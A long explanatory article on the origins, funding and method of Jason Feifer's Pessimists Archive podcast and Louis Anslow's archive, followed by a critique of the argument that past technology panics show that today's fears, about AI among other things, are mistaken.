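# Jason Feifer and the Pessimists Archive podcast: origins, method and collaborators

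## Who made the Pessimists Archive, and how did it become two projects?

The Pessimists Archive is a collection of old newspaper and magazine clippings in which people worry about things that later became ordinary, such as bicycles, novels, radio and the Walkman. Louis Anslow, a writer and technologist, started it and still runs it through social media, a website and a newsletter. The American journalist Jason Feifer hosted a companion podcast for about six and a half years. The podcast began under the archive's name, became Build for Tomorrow in early 2021 and stopped in March 2023. Because the two projects shared a name for so long, people can easily credit one man with the other's work, and some of the dates people give are also wrong.

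Pessimists Archive aims to teach people about "the history of technophobia and moral panics" and to preserve the record of it, according to its *About* page. A moral panic is a spell of public alarm about a supposed threat to society, out of proportion to the harm. When the supposed threat is a new device, medium or technique, the alarm is called a technology panic. The psychologist Amy Orben has written about a "Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics", and Feifer listed that work at the top of his notes for a 2020 episode, which survive in iVoox's *Pessimists Archive*, the podcast directory's copy of the feed. Both terms imply that the fear was excessive, and for much of the archive's material that judgment is made with a century of hindsight.

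### From a Twitter feed to a podcast

For most of the podcast's life, Feifer's day job was editor in chief of the business magazine *Entrepreneur*. He had previously been an editor at *Fast Company*, another business magazine, and before that a newspaper reporter.

The fullest account of how Feifer met Anslow is the Charles Koch Foundation's *Pessimists Archive* (2019), a profile of the show. In 2016 Feifer came across a Twitter feed, @PessimistsArc, that posted snippets of nineteenth-century articles in which people complained about bicycles and the like. He felt as if he had made it himself "in a parallel universe". He wrote to Anslow, who had started the feed, and they soon agreed to make a podcast on the same subject, with Feifer as host. This account comes from Feifer, three years after the event. It is unclear how long the feed had been running when he found it, but it was older than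 the podcast. Feifer later described it as popular, with its own audience, which he expected to understand the show's name.

The podcast began in 2016, though it is often dated to 2017. Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products, lists the first episode, on the Walkman, under September 2016 on its page *The makers behind Pessimists Archive Podcast* (2016). The episode's contents fit that date. It covers a New Jersey town that fined people for wearing headphones in the street, under a ban that took effect in October 1982. Feifer tells listeners that he is speaking to one of the councillors responsible "34 years after that ban", which places the interview in the autumn of 2016. He also says that a guest, the writer Rebecca Tuhus-Dubrow, has a book on the Walkman coming out "next year", and the book appeared in 2017.

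The blogger Erin Wade wrote in *Pessimist Archive Podcast*, in December 2017, that the show had been out for about a year, which is consistent with this. Her remark alone would also allow a start in early 2017, and loose statements like it may be the source of the wrong date. The listing and the episode together make an early 2017 start unlikely.

### Who did what

In the closing credits of that first episode, Feifer named Anslow as the creator of Pessimists Archive and the episode's editor. Feifer wrote the narration and did the interviews. He brought in Isaac Butler, a writer and theatre director, who read the old columns aloud and introduced himself as the "voice of panic".

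By 2020 more people were involved. At the end of an April episode about what good might come of the pandemic, Feifer described the show as "me and Louis Anslow" and then thanked a researcher, a webmaster and a sound editor, Alec Bayliss, who now did the job Anslow had done at the start. The show was still partly a household operation. Feifer recorded that episode at the family home in Boulder, Colorado, and thanked his parents for looking after the children. In a September episode on foreign interference in American elections, two other performers, Gia Mora and Brent Rose, read the articles, and Feifer also thanked Pen Name Consulting, a firm that would soon have a large effect on the show.

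Anslow's role on the podcast by then is less clear. The credits listed him as one of two partners but gave him no specific task. Timber's *A Breakthrough in Growth From Advertising*, an article on a site about podcasting, describes Feifer as the writer, producer and host, which leaves little for Anslow to have done. Anslow presumably contributed the material, as well as the feed that Feifer recommended to listeners at the end of episodes.

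Only Feifer hosted the podcast. HackerNoon's *Pessimists Archive* (2020) lists the two men as co-hosts, but the error is in a short summary that HackerNoon, a technology site, added when it republished Timber's article. Timber names Feifer alone as the host.

It is less clear who created the podcast. In 2016 Feifer credited Anslow, and Product Hunt lists Anslow, then the founder of Newtrust, as the maker. In 2019 Feifer said the two had developed the idea together. By 2021 he was writing about "my podcast", which he said he had created "alongside a popular Twitter feed", without naming Anslow. These accounts don't flatly contradict each other, because for four years "Pessimists Archive" could mean either the feed or the show. The reading that fits them all is that Anslow made the archive, the two men devised the podcast together, and Feifer did most of the work on episodes.

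### Listeners and sponsors

The show grew slowly at first. Wade counted nine episodes by December 2017, each about half an hour long, and remarked on the "casual release schedule", which averaged about one episode every seven weeks. The Charles Koch Foundation counted 16 topics in March 2019. After the show ended, the feed on Podbean's *Build For Tomorrow* page listed 62 entries. That is slightly more than the number of finished episodes, because it includes at least one announcement and an interview that Feifer gave on another programme. Even so, the show released roughly one episode a month in its last four years.

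Timber gives the only meaningful audience figures, an average of 50,000 listeners an episode in about 2020 and "millions" over the show's lifetime. They call for some caution because the writer discloses having worked for Feifer at *Fast Company*, and such figures normally come from the podcaster. At 50,000 listeners each, it takes forty episodes to reach two million, so "millions" must either include people who went back to older episodes or count downloads as listeners. The article's title also indicates that some of the growth was paid for. None of this makes 50,000 implausible, and it is a large audience for an independent history show.

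Part of the money came from ordinary podcast advertising. Listeners in 2020 heard Feifer recommend a buckwheat pillow and an online counselling service. They also heard him recommend the podcast of Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm with an obvious interest in optimism about technology. (Its co-founder Marc Andreessen is now among the admirers whom the Pessimists Archive newsletter quotes.)

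The other known source of support was the network of organisations around Charles Koch, the industrialist who has long funded free-market causes in the United States. In the April 2020 credits, Feifer said the show was "supported in part by the Charles Koch Foundation". In September the credit went to its sister body, the Charles Koch Institute, and Feifer read out an invitation for scholars and "creators who focus on embracing innovation" to apply for support. Two months later, the sponsors' offers in Build For Tomorrow's *How to Communicate With the Future* included a discount on Koch's book *Believe in People* with the code KOCH20.

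It is unclear when the support began or how much it came to. The foundation's admiring profile of March 2019, one of its "Impact Stories", doesn't mention a grant. That May, the think tank TechFreedom interviewed the Koch Institute's director of technology policy, and the show notes, TechFreedom's *Seeing the Silver Lining in the Current Techlash* (2019), refer listeners to the institute's work and the podcast in the same sentence. So there was a friendly connection by the spring of 2019 and funding by the spring of 2020.

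Feifer was already arguing in the first episode, in 2016, that the fears of the past had been foolish and that people ought to learn from them, so the funding did not produce the argument. But the 2019 profile counts for less as outside praise, because its publisher was paying for the show about a year later.

### The new name

The two projects ended up with different names for marketing reasons, according to *I made changes. It was scary. Here’s what I learned!*, which Feifer sent to his newsletter subscribers on the day of the change. Fans had told him that they recommended the show to friends, who refused to listen because "Pessimists Archive" sounded like a bummer. The show was meant to be cheerful. Its name made sense to people who followed the Twitter feed and already got the joke, but Feifer had not considered how strangers would take it. He writes that he had known of the problem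 for a long time and had hoped it would go away.

He then hired Pen Name Consulting, whose co-founder Adam Bornstein is a friend, to help the show grow. The firm sent listeners a survey and offered a $50 gift card to anyone willing to talk by phone. An interviewer, Richelle DeVoe, asked them what they liked and why they did not listen more or recommend the show more often. Many had at first expected the podcast to make them feel bad. Feifer, who thought he was making a history programme, was astonished that listeners valued it for making them feel more resilient about the future.

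After that he cancelled advertising, put off working with a new publicity firm and shelved a paid drive for newsletter subscribers. He kept releasing episodes but no longer said the show's name in them. The search for a new name took months. Feifer and the consultants checked dozens of candidates against the titles of other shows and available web addresses, and he tried them out on people he trusted inside and outside the podcast business. Once they had chosen Build for Tomorrow, they set a launch date and planned backwards from it. On the day, Feifer changed the title and artwork, released a five-minute explanation and offered to write personally to any friend a listener wanted to win over. His newsletter, until then The Feifer Five, took the same name.

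As market research, the survey has an obvious gap, because only people whom the name had not driven away filled it in. The evidence about everyone else comes from what fans reported about their friends, and Feifer offers no before-and-after figures to show that the new name brought those people in. He admits that he lost some momentum because of the pause. Still, fans had no particular reason to invent the complaint, and plenty of them had felt the same reluctance themselves.

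The podcast was rebranded in early 2021. Boulder Weekly's *‘Build For Tomorrow’*, an interview with Feifer, describes the rebranding as recent and mentions a forthcoming episode he thought of while ordering a takeaway cocktail on New Year's Eve. This timing fits the September 2020 credits, which thank Pen Name, and the months of searching that followed. Boulder Weekly also describes the show under its earlier name as a collaboration with Anslow. It is unclear whether Anslow remained involved after the change.

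Feifer promised subscribers "the same show you love", which was fair in one sense, because the subject matter had begun to change well before the name did. The early episodes were mostly about a single object that nobody minds any more. Vaccination was an exception, since people still argue about it, and Feifer told the Charles Koch Foundation that he had to be talked into covering it. By 2020 he was introducing the programme as "a show about how change happens", and episodes about objects ran alongside others with looser themes. One episode that summer told the story of a photograph he had taken on the New York subway of two very different men sharing a pair of earbuds. Another was about why every American election is supposedly the most important of our lifetime.

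Under the new name, the podcast drifted further, towards advice. Its last episodes include one on how to stop obsessing over past mistakes and one on the myth that each person has a fixed "learning style". Some still covered history, such as one at the end of 2022 about what people in 1923 had predicted for the century ahead. Feifer also used the new name as the title of a book, *Build for Tomorrow*, which came out in September 2022, though he kept describing it in his episode notes as "almost here" until the end of December.

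The last full episode, on learning styles, came out on February 23, 2023. On March 14, Feifer posted a short item titled "My New Podcast", with what he called important news about Build for Tomorrow and a link to *Help Wanted*, a work-advice show. Podbean lists nothing after that item.

### The archive on its own

Anslow kept the old name and subject. The Daily Beast, where he has written opinion pieces, calls him the archive's curator on its *Louis Anslow* page. Stephen McBride, introducing an interview with him for the Rational Optimist Society in *New Podcast*, uses "founder", "creator" and "curator" within a few lines. The newsletter has become the main outlet for Anslow's longer pieces. It was weekly by September 2020, when Feifer advertised it on the podcast, but the Pessimists Archive published only five posts between New Year's Day and November 10, 2026, all by Anslow. Several compare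 an old quarrel with a current one about AI, and the latest returns to the Walkman.

The archive has also produced its own audio, which adds to the confusion over names. In its *Pessimists Aloud Podcast*, a professional actor reads the archive's articles over music from digitised records. In May 2025 the newsletter tried a cheaper method, using NotebookLM, Google's tool for turning documents into spoken conversation, to generate an audio version of one post, which it checked for errors and misquotations before publishing. Neither is connected to Feifer's show, although the newsletter's menu still lists the "Pessimists Archive Podcast".

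Reletter's *Pessimists Archive Newsletter*, a directory entry that counted 117 issues by about May 2026, classes the newsletter as "freemium", meaning that some of it is free and subscribers can pay for more. The archive also sells merchandise and invites enquiries from advertisers, partners and anyone who wants to license its material. On its *About* page, it thanks its institutional backers for their support "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress". The Koch acknowledgements of 2020 concerned the podcast and are not evidence that Koch money funds the archive today.

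## How did an episode turn old clippings into a story?

Feifer's episodes mostly followed the same order. He chose something that had once alarmed people, gathered old newspaper and magazine articles about it, and had actors or colleagues read the best passages aloud. Then he interviewed historians and, if the events were recent enough, people who had lived through them. With their help he explained the larger social change that had upset people, and finished with something that worries people now. After the show was renamed, Feifer described it as starting from a present-day concern and working backwards, but he had already opened the first episode that way.

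An episode could draw on many written sources and interviews. In iVoox's copy of the feed, the notes for an episode on refrigerators list an 1848 New Orleans newspaper calling for ice, a 1924 trade journal on whether the refrigerator would ruin the ice man, a 1927 advertisement for natural ice and three books by Jonathan Rees on the history of refrigeration. For an episode on birthday parties, which some people in the nineteenth century thought would spoil children, Feifer interviewed five academics and an author.

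Feifer told the Charles Koch Foundation that his "ground rule" was to choose subjects so thoroughly settled that nobody today knew anyone had objected to them. This ruled out television, because people still make the old complaints about it, but allowed the umbrella, because hardly anyone knows that the British were once upset about it. The rule suits a comic history show, which depends on surprise. But it also means that Feifer knew how each story ended before he picked it, which matters for the argument he builds on these stories.

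Feifer had to be talked into covering vaccination, which broke the rule. He considered the science settled but could see that the public was still arguing about it, so he kept the episode to the past. It begins with a smallpox outbreak in Boston in 1901, when the city vaccinated 400,000 people and opponents protested that the treatment was unnecessary and intrusive. One of them, a doctor named Immanuel Pfeiffer, walked through a quarantined smallpox ward to make the point. The quarrel between personal liberty and the public good was much the same as today's, but Feifer left listeners to make the comparison themselves.

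Feifer took a similar approach in the Pessimists Archive episode on the horseless carriage, where he calls environmental concerns about cars "very real" and then limits the story to the earliest days of motoring. A commenter on *The best antidote to fear of the new* (2017), a post recommending the show on the discussion site MetaFilter, objected that cars really are frightening because they kill people, damage the planet and have made cities worse. A story that stops in the first years of motoring can't cover much of that harm, so Feifer's choice of period could matter as much as his choice of subject.

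### The Walkman episode

Feifer begins the first episode with smartphones. He plays a clip from a 2012 TED talk in which the academic and author Sherry Turkle says that the devices in our pockets "don't only change what we do, they change who we are." He then imagines the Turkles of earlier centuries worrying about telephones, bicycles and novels, and uses the same clip to finish their sentence. He says we love all those things now, so the fears were foolish. The editing is funny, and it gives listeners the conclusion before they hear any evidence about the Walkman.

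The episode then turns to the Walkman's arrival. Stephen Bayley, a design historian, remembers a BBC crew passing an early model around the cabin of a flight to New York while people marvelled at the sound. The Walkman went on sale in Japan in 1979 and reached America the next year. Owners there at first greeted each other in the street like drivers of the same expensive car. By 1982, one in eleven American homes had a Walkman, and the newspapers had turned against it.

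Feifer gives the newspaper and date for each clipping before Isaac Butler reads it. A wire story in the *Reading Eagle* of November 30, 1981, reports that critics predict personal stereos will "kill the art of conversation." In the *Chicago Tribune* that August, the columnist Bob Greene is appalled to find teenagers wearing headphones at the Ohio State Fair and concludes that society must be about to collapse. A graduate student at the University of Wisconsin, writing in the *Milwaukee Journal* in September 1982, can't see how any sane person could be duped into buying a personal stereo. Only the columnist Mary McGrory is friendly to the Walkman, which she prefers to the giant portable radio because its owner keeps the music to himself.

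These don't all show the same thing. The wire story passes on other people's predictions, and Greene was surely joking, at least in part, since a state fair is little basis for a claim about the collapse of society. A humorous column and an earnest one sound equally hysterical when read aloud by a man billed as the "voice of panic".

Feifer also went beyond the clippings and tracked down two of the critics. The psychologist Philip Zimbardo, best known for the Stanford Prison Experiment, had told the Gannett news service in 1982 that the Walkman was socially isolating and made people "irrelevant for other people." Asked whether he still agreed, Zimbardo replied through an assistant that the statement had been "rather prescient" and that video games and online pornography were now making things worse, especially for young men. Feifer reads the reply in full, then says "we'll leave that there,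 I suppose" and moves on. The graduate student, now a dean at a Christian school in Texas, wrote back that the column was the work of "an adolescent ranting" about things he could not understand.

One critic stood firm and the other recanted, but we can't tell from their answers whether the Walkman made people lonelier. Feifer offers no measurements of this and turns to what the device stood for. Rebecca Tuhus-Dubrow, who was then finishing her history of the Walkman, places it in Ronald Reagan's America, when individualism was displacing the more collective ideals of the 1960s. She thinks people found it unsettling to share a space with someone who wasn't sharing the experience of being there. Feifer concludes that people mistook the Walkman, a symptom of this change, for its cause. He used the same explanation for years. In a 2020 episode, he says that people who disliked women's growing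 role at work had blamed bicycles, novels and teddy bears.

The story then narrows to Woodbridge, New Jersey. At least nine states had banned headphones for drivers by 1982, but Woodbridge also banned them for cyclists and for pedestrians crossing the street, with a $50 fine and up to 15 days in jail. Robert Gawroniak, the council president, told CBS that the town had seen many near misses. Nobody there had been hurt, though cars had hit a couple of headphone wearers elsewhere in the country.

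Feifer suggests that Woodbridge fined people for wearing headphones because the town was already anxious about change. Ken Gardner, a later council president, recalls that new blocks of flats were bringing congestion and that a mayor had won office largely by promising to stop them. Feifer, who sat through many planning meetings as a young reporter, recognises the mood. His guess is reasonable, but plenty of American towns were arguing about development in 1982 without imposing such fines. Feifer is also the only person in the episode who connects the flats to the headphones, and Gardner was at school when that mayor was elected.

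On the day the ban took effect, Oscar Gross came from neighbouring Perth Amboy to break it. He was a Second World War veteran and a widower who had retired from Woolworth's to bring up his son. He walked up to a traffic officer, put on his son's headphones, asked what the officer was going to do about it and crossed the street. The officer gave him a ticket, even though the headphones weren't plugged into anything. Gross went on national television, said he would go to jail to prove his point and promised to appeal as far as the courts would let him. A friend, Fran, tells Feifer that people in the area started bringing Gross their own problems with officials.

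So far, this is the kind of story the show was made to tell. But shortly before Gross was due in court, a 15-year-old boy in a nearby town walked into traffic while wearing a Walkman and died. Gross was heartbroken, and he dropped the appeal and praised the ban.

Feifer is open about his disappointment. He tells listeners that he is "predisposed to not fearing technology" and had wanted "a cleaner version of this history", in which Gross was right all along and the town ended up looking silly. He grants that the Walkman was dangerous to some people before they adjusted to it, and that it changed how people behave in public. But he rejects Turkle's stronger claim that it changed who people are, arguing that they had both private time and social time before and after the Walkman.

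Feifer's closing argument may be right, but it answers the worry about who we are, which came from columnists and psychologists. Woodbridge's stated reason for the ban was road safety. On that question, the death is the best evidence in the episode, and it supports the council's concern about danger, though one death can't show that a ban was the right remedy.

Feifer ends the story in the present with Gawroniak, who now thinks the ban may have been a bit much. It was still on the books in 2016, but the police never enforced it. Gawroniak now worries about his grandchildren, who text each other from across the room. Feifer asks whether those fears might look unfounded in twenty years. "Probably so," says Gawroniak, adding that we can't see what is coming. The exchange works very well as the end of a story, though the question is somewhat leading and a retired councillor's guess is not evidence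 about smartphones.

### Umbrellas, chain stores and a hat seller

Motives differed in other episodes. The Charles Koch Foundation summarises three for the British dislike of umbrellas. Some people thought that being cold and wet built national character. London's coachmen stood to lose money because they relied on rain to bring them passengers. Many people disliked umbrellas because the French had taken them up first.

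Money is much more central to the 2019 episode on chain stores. Feifer cites Huey Long, the governor of Louisiana, who said he would rather have thieves and gangsters in the state than chain stores, and a Texas congressman who compared the stores to Hitler's methods. Between 1931 and 1939, 27 of the 48 states passed laws to hold the chains back. Feifer's best find is a 1914 article in a trade journal for pharmacists, which repeatedly calls chain stores evil and then admits that "our opposition is primarily for our own immediate interest." He says he couldn't recall anyone else being so open about their self-interest in his years of making the podcast.

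The episode also includes people who welcomed the chains, whom the angry speeches left out. Small shops were often expensive, and Black customers in particular had little choice but to buy from white shopkeepers who overcharged them. When the grocery chain A&P arrived, many of them became its keenest supporters.

This account relies heavily on Rob Atkinson, the president of a technology think tank and co-author of a book praising big business. Feifer discloses Atkinson's views, interviews two academic historians and plays a clip of Tim Wu, a law professor who thinks big companies have become dangerously powerful. Feifer also quotes a historian's finding that writers of many backgrounds portrayed neighbourhood grocers as profiteers, which supports Atkinson's claim about prices, but Atkinson is the only source for the claim about Black shoppers.

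The closing credits thank the Charles Koch Foundation for its support. The foundation discusses this episode in its March 2019 profile, so it was very probably already funding the show by then.

Feifer admits that, even after learning this history, he still dislikes seeing the same shops everywhere. But he draws a lesson for business, that people who feel threatened put all their energy into resisting and none into competing. He takes it from a short 1920 story in *The New York Times*, in which a travelling salesman scolds a grumpy pharmacist for treating customers as a nuisance. "Resistance is for losers," Feifer concludes. He later reissued the episode on his business podcast, *Problem Solvers*, as *The Terrible Lesson of Chain Stores*. The lesson fits the pharmacist better than it fits the period. By Feifer's own account, the chains won because they bought in bulk and sold for less, and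 an independent shop could not have matched A&P's prices by treating its customers better.

The story of an 1896 hat seller is the clearest example of this kind of moral. Feifer told the Charles Koch Foundation about a reporter who asked tradesmen how the bicycle was affecting them. A bar owner complained that cyclists drank more water than beer, and a cobbler complained that they wanted lighter shoes. A man who sold fancy felt hats was losing customers to the cycling cap, so he proposed a law forcing every cyclist to buy two felt hats a year. Entrepreneurs laugh at this story, and Feifer then tells them they have all done some version of the same thing. In his view, the man should have seen his business as selling hats and made whatever hats people wanted.

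The advice is sensible enough, but the anecdote is weak historical evidence. It doesn't include the name of the newspaper or the seller, and the two-hats law sounds like something a shopkeeper might say to amuse a reporter. Feifer uses the anecdote as a parable, and its lesson would hold even if the story were invented.

### The same story in the archive

Pessimists Archive sometimes presents a clipping without a narrator. A 2021 post consists of a headline about students abandoning computing as the "fad fades", credited to page 9 of the *Bismarck Tribune* of January 20, 1987. Anyone with access to a newspaper database can find the page in minutes. But readers can't tell from the headline alone who called computers a fad, or whether students really were leaving the field that year. If they were, the paper was reporting a fact, and the headline isn't evidence of panic. The archive's audio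 series, *Pessimists Aloud*, gives more of the original. One episode covers a *New York Times* article of October 1903, which suggested that a flying machine might be one to ten million years away, and the episode notes link to the page.

Anslow's longer posts fall between a clipping and an episode. Pessimists Archive's *The Forgotten War on the Walkman* (2025), published on the device's 46th anniversary, retells the Woodbridge story in a few paragraphs, with no interviews of its own. Anslow adds headlines and insults from intellectuals, including Allan Bloom and the anti-technology writer John Zerzan, and credits the insults to a 1999 article in *Reason* magazine. Freethink's republished version, under the same title, describes the collage of headlines in words: Walkmans are a menace, people want bans, personal stereos will isolate us.

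The post adds that a judge fined Gross $50 and later suspended the fine, and that Gross complained of not even getting the chance to say he was willing to go to jail. Feifer had left this out. The post also ends differently from the episode. Anslow writes that Gross backed out after someone was killed crossing the street in headphones, and calls this kind of tragedy the "unavoidable price of freedom." The post omits the victim's age and the fact that Gross came to support the ban, though Feifer reported both in the episode, which Anslow had edited. Without these details, a reader would think Gross had given up the fight rather than changed his mind.

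The podcast had more room for that sort of complication, and a critic writing in The American Scholar's *Pessimists and Progress* thought it was at its best when describing the jolt people felt when they first encountered an innovation. It is harder to check, though, because listeners can't see the page an actor is reading from or what came before and after the passage. Feifer's spoken dates and published notes partly make up for this. There are also transcripts, but the one for the Walkman episode attributes Bayley's words to Tuhus-Dubrow and Butler's readings to Greene. The interviews can't be looked up anywhere else.

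Anslow returned to the subject on November 10, 2026, in a post that Pessimists Archive lists as "Walkman Headphones: from Vice to Virtue". Sony had brought back the original headphones the day before with colourful, interchangeable foam pads (Hahn, 2026, *Sony revives classic Walkman headphones as MDR-3R*), which probably prompted the post. In both posts, Anslow argues that people who miss the 1980s have forgotten how much the decade worried people at the time.

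Some of the newsletter's readers draw the opposite conclusion. In a comment on the 2025 post, one tells Anslow that much of the pessimism in the archive has turned out to be "largely correct", citing the Walkman. Another thinks the critics were right because so many people now wear earbuds.

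## Do past panics show that present fears are mistaken?

Feifer built the podcast on the track-record argument that people were wrong to fear new technology in the past, so they are probably wrong to fear it now. But a collection of unfounded fears can't show how often such fears turn out to be wrong. The clippings do support a more modest claim, that alarm on its own is weak evidence of danger.

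### How Feifer put it

Feifer has made the argument more boldly at some times than at others. In the first episode he asked why people always say that "this time it's different", and then, "Why can't we trust our own history?" Nicholas Phillips singled out that passage in *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* (Quillette, 2019), the fullest critique of the show. Feifer was even blunter in 2019, when he told the Charles Koch Foundation that "if they were wrong then, today's people are likely wrong, too."

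Feifer (2018) had been more careful a few months earlier in *Why do we keep panicking over tech?*, an opinion article for *The Washington Post*. He wrote that current fears might "turn out to be justified" but that the track record of technological fear-mongering was "not strong". He had learned from years of reading old doomsaying with Anslow that people have little idea how an innovation will affect the world in the long run, and that the impact is "almost never as bad as predicted." The first lesson applies equally to optimistic forecasts, which Phillips suggests could fill an "Optimists' Archive".

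After the podcast changed its name, Feifer added an argument from probability. He told Boulder Weekly that modern human behaviour began 50,000 years ago, so it is "statistically unlikely" that everything changes in the short time we are alive. This argument depends on change coming at a steady rate. But as Phillips says, for nearly all of settled history each generation lived much as its parents had, and most of the archive's inventions date from the last two or three centuries. People aren't spread evenly over the 50,000 years either, since roughly one in fifteen of all those ever born is alive now. And a warning about a particular product can be right even when not everything is changing.

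Feifer also told the paper that seeing danger where there is none "genuinely slows innovation." This claim is about the effect of fear rather than its accuracy, and he offered no measurement of it. In the *Post* he had written that innovation is "always opposed but rarely stopped." Both could be true if fear delays innovations that arrive anyway. But someone who studies only the innovations that people now take for granted will never find one that opposition stopped.

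Feifer gave a better example of the harm in the *Post* article. Nineteenth-century doctors warned women that novels would drive them insane and that bicycles would displace the uterus. A woman who stayed off a bicycle because of these warnings lost something, whatever the doctors' motives. Feifer wrote that the goal, "of course", was to restrict women's access to the world. He sounded less sure in Reason's *Pessimists Archive Podcaster Jason Feifer Debunks Past Panics*, a friendly interview from 2019, where he said he always wondered whether people really believed in the health problems.

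### Anslow's versions

Anslow has names for several mistakes that people make about technology, not all of which involve fear. In *The Franklin Fallacy, Why We Misjudge New Technologies*, a talk at a conference on the Ethereum blockchain, Anslow (2024) named one after a remark attributed to Benjamin Franklin. When asked what use a hot-air balloon was, Franklin supposedly replied, "What good is a newborn baby?" The fallacy is to dismiss a technology because of what it can't do yet. In a panic, by contrast, people usually overestimate a technology's power.

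Pessimists Archive's *Aeroplanes, Airships and Beta Bias* describes the related mistake of comparing the first version of something with a mature rival. In 1908, a week after the Wright brothers' public flight, the *Manchester Guardian* saw no practical use for the aeroplane. The Wrights had reached only 20 feet, where anyone with a gun could hit them, while airships cruised at 650 feet and carried many people. Six years later aeroplanes were flying reconnaissance in the First World War, and soon carrying weapons. One reader replied that airships were hardly mature in 1908, because they kept crashing, and that they remained better for long commercial flights until the end of the 1930s.

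Even if the example holds, it gives little reason to think present fears are mistaken, because people who underrate what a young technology will become are likely to underrate its dangers as well as its uses.

In *Luddite Populism*, a recorded conversation with Anslow, Tracinski uses the title phrase as a political complaint about hostility to technology on both left and right, which he says feeds illiberalism. Anslow also blames a "scarcity bias" for making people nostalgic for a past that never existed. He may be right about the politics, but a fear can be correct even if demagogues exploit it.

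Anslow comes closest to Feifer's argument in a Freethink article on Pac-Man's 45th birthday, about a surgeon general's warning that the game could make children violent. According to the article's summary, officials' warnings about video games were "never proven true", and officials "may be making the same mistake with social media." This wording is suitably cautious, though warnings that were never proven true have not necessarily been proved false.

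### A record with no hits

Admirers have mostly accepted the project's premise. The psychologist Steven Pinker took for granted that today's worries are moral panics when he called the project "invaluable in putting today's tech moral panics in historical perspective". Pessimists Archive prints the remark alongside praise from the investor Marc Andreessen and the computer scientist Andrew Ng.

James McWilliams, the historian who reviewed the podcast for The American Scholar, admired its research but not its outlook. He particularly liked the episode about the bicycle, whose speed some people in the 1890s thought would warp a rider's features into "bicycle face". Feifer reminds listeners that hardly anyone had ever travelled faster than a galloping horse, so experts had no idea what such speed would do to the body. But McWilliams thought too many episodes suffered from a "whiggish" belief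 that all technological change is progress by definition. His criticism is fair to the show's tone but a little hard on Feifer, who admitted that the Walkman had been dangerous to some people and told the Koch Foundation that fears about television's effect on politics were still being tested.

Slow Boring's *The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy* describes the same mistake in general terms, as the belief that because technology has made people much better off overall, each new technology must be good. The writer kept abandoning drafts because it seemed impossible that anyone believed something so obviously untrue. Hardly anyone does when it is stated that directly, but it is easier to believe after an hour of funny stories about past panics over umbrellas and chess.

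Feifer's rule of sticking to settled subjects kept out fears that came true and most of those that people still argue about. This fault is called selection on the outcome, or choosing cases because of how they ended. Listeners had noticed it by 2017, and one joked, "They should do thalidomide or asbestos next," in the MetaFilter discussion *The best antidote to fear of the new*.

Suppose people feared 100 technologies and 30 of the fears came true. A collector who records only the other 70 will have a collection in which every fear was mistaken. If 90 of the fears had come true, the collection would have only ten cases, but every fear in it would still be mistaken. Nobody could work out from either collection how often people were right to worry.

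Even a complete count of false alarms wouldn't settle how seriously to take the next alarm. Suppose 30 of 100 feared technologies did serious harm, compared with five of 100 that nobody feared. Fear would be wrong 70 percent of the time, yet a feared technology would be six times as likely to do serious harm as one nobody feared. These numbers are invented, and nobody has the real ones.

Scott Alexander made much the same objection in a 2024 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, replying to people who cited old scares about coffee to dismiss worries about AI. He argued that anyone using past panics as a guide would have to show that false alarms are more common than failures to worry enough, and he listed tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin among the failures. He added that an example someone went looking for should hardly change your mind. The forum post *AI risk and survivorship bias* (2023)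 instead corrects the premise, arguing that the examples show that people overestimate the risks of technologies that turned out to be safe. This does not help with a technology whose safety is still in question.

Economic history gives Feifer better support. In *Historical predictions that technology would bring calamity have largely failed*, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth start from three prominent concerns about technology rather than a list of things everyone now likes. Their conclusion, stated in the title, is stronger evidence than a dozen more examples like the umbrella, but it concerns broad fears and can't establish whether a particular chemical is safe.

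### Leaded petrol

In April 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead poisoning from petrol would develop very gradually. Mielke (2018), in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, quotes his prediction that leaded petrol would be in "nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens". *The New York Times* headline on the story, "Sees Deadly Gas a Peril in Streets", would have got a laugh if the podcast's "voice of panic" had read it aloud.

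Alice Hamilton, one of the country's leading authorities on lead, shared Henderson's concern. She told a government conference that May that she doubted any measures could protect the public, according to Cosmos' *Pioneering doctor was against lead in petrol*. *Ethyl lead gas history* recounts that refinery workers had already died after going violently insane. The manufacturers carried on, and by 1950 nearly all petrol contained lead.

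The oil and lead industries delayed government limits on lead in petrol for fifty years, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. Mielke, who testified to Congress for a ban, says new American cars needed unleaded petrol from 1975 because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers then had to fit. The government ordered a rapid reduction of lead in petrol in 1986, and the lead in children's blood fell sharply over the period. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review from 2022, calls the lead additive "a catastrophe for global health" that damaged the intelligence of millions of children.

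Someone collecting past panics in 1950 could easily have counted Henderson's warning as a false alarm, because leaded petrol was everywhere and drivers took it for granted. People forgot the early opposition so thoroughly that when Chicago banned leaded petrol in 1984, *The New York Times* called the ordinance the first of its kind, although the paper had covered city and state bans in the 1920s. For much of the century, leaded petrol would have come close to meeting Feifer's test.

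Asbestos had early critics as well. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that its dust harmed workers, but Britain did not ban the last kinds until 1999.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged cases of regulators acting on a danger that didn't exist. They judged only four to be false alarms: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. About a third of the 88 were real risks, including acid rain, and in another third the science was unsettled.

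Hansen and Tickner counted a false alarm only if a government had acted on it and scientists were confident that there was no harm, so their results don't show that fears are nearly always right. The scare about autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was excluded because no government had acted on it, and "bicycle face" presumably would have been excluded for the same reason. The agency's earlier volume, from 2001, had covered only warnings that people wrongly ignored, which is the reverse of the archive's method. But the 88 cases came mostly from books and articles about overreaction, which had therefore wrongly listed a good many real dangers as debunked scares.

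### Why some fears only look foolish

Some critics correctly predicted changes that later generations didn't mind. Feifer told *Boulder Weekly* that kings and sultans had banned coffee because they feared it stimulated radical thought. Alexander points out that people did organise in coffee houses before both the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. In the *Post*, Feifer made fun of a Princeton dean who complained in the 1920s that cars let unchaperoned young people drive somewhere other than church on a Sunday. Phillips replies that the moralists correctly expected cars to encourage dating and casual sex, but wrongly thought a good society couldn't survive it.

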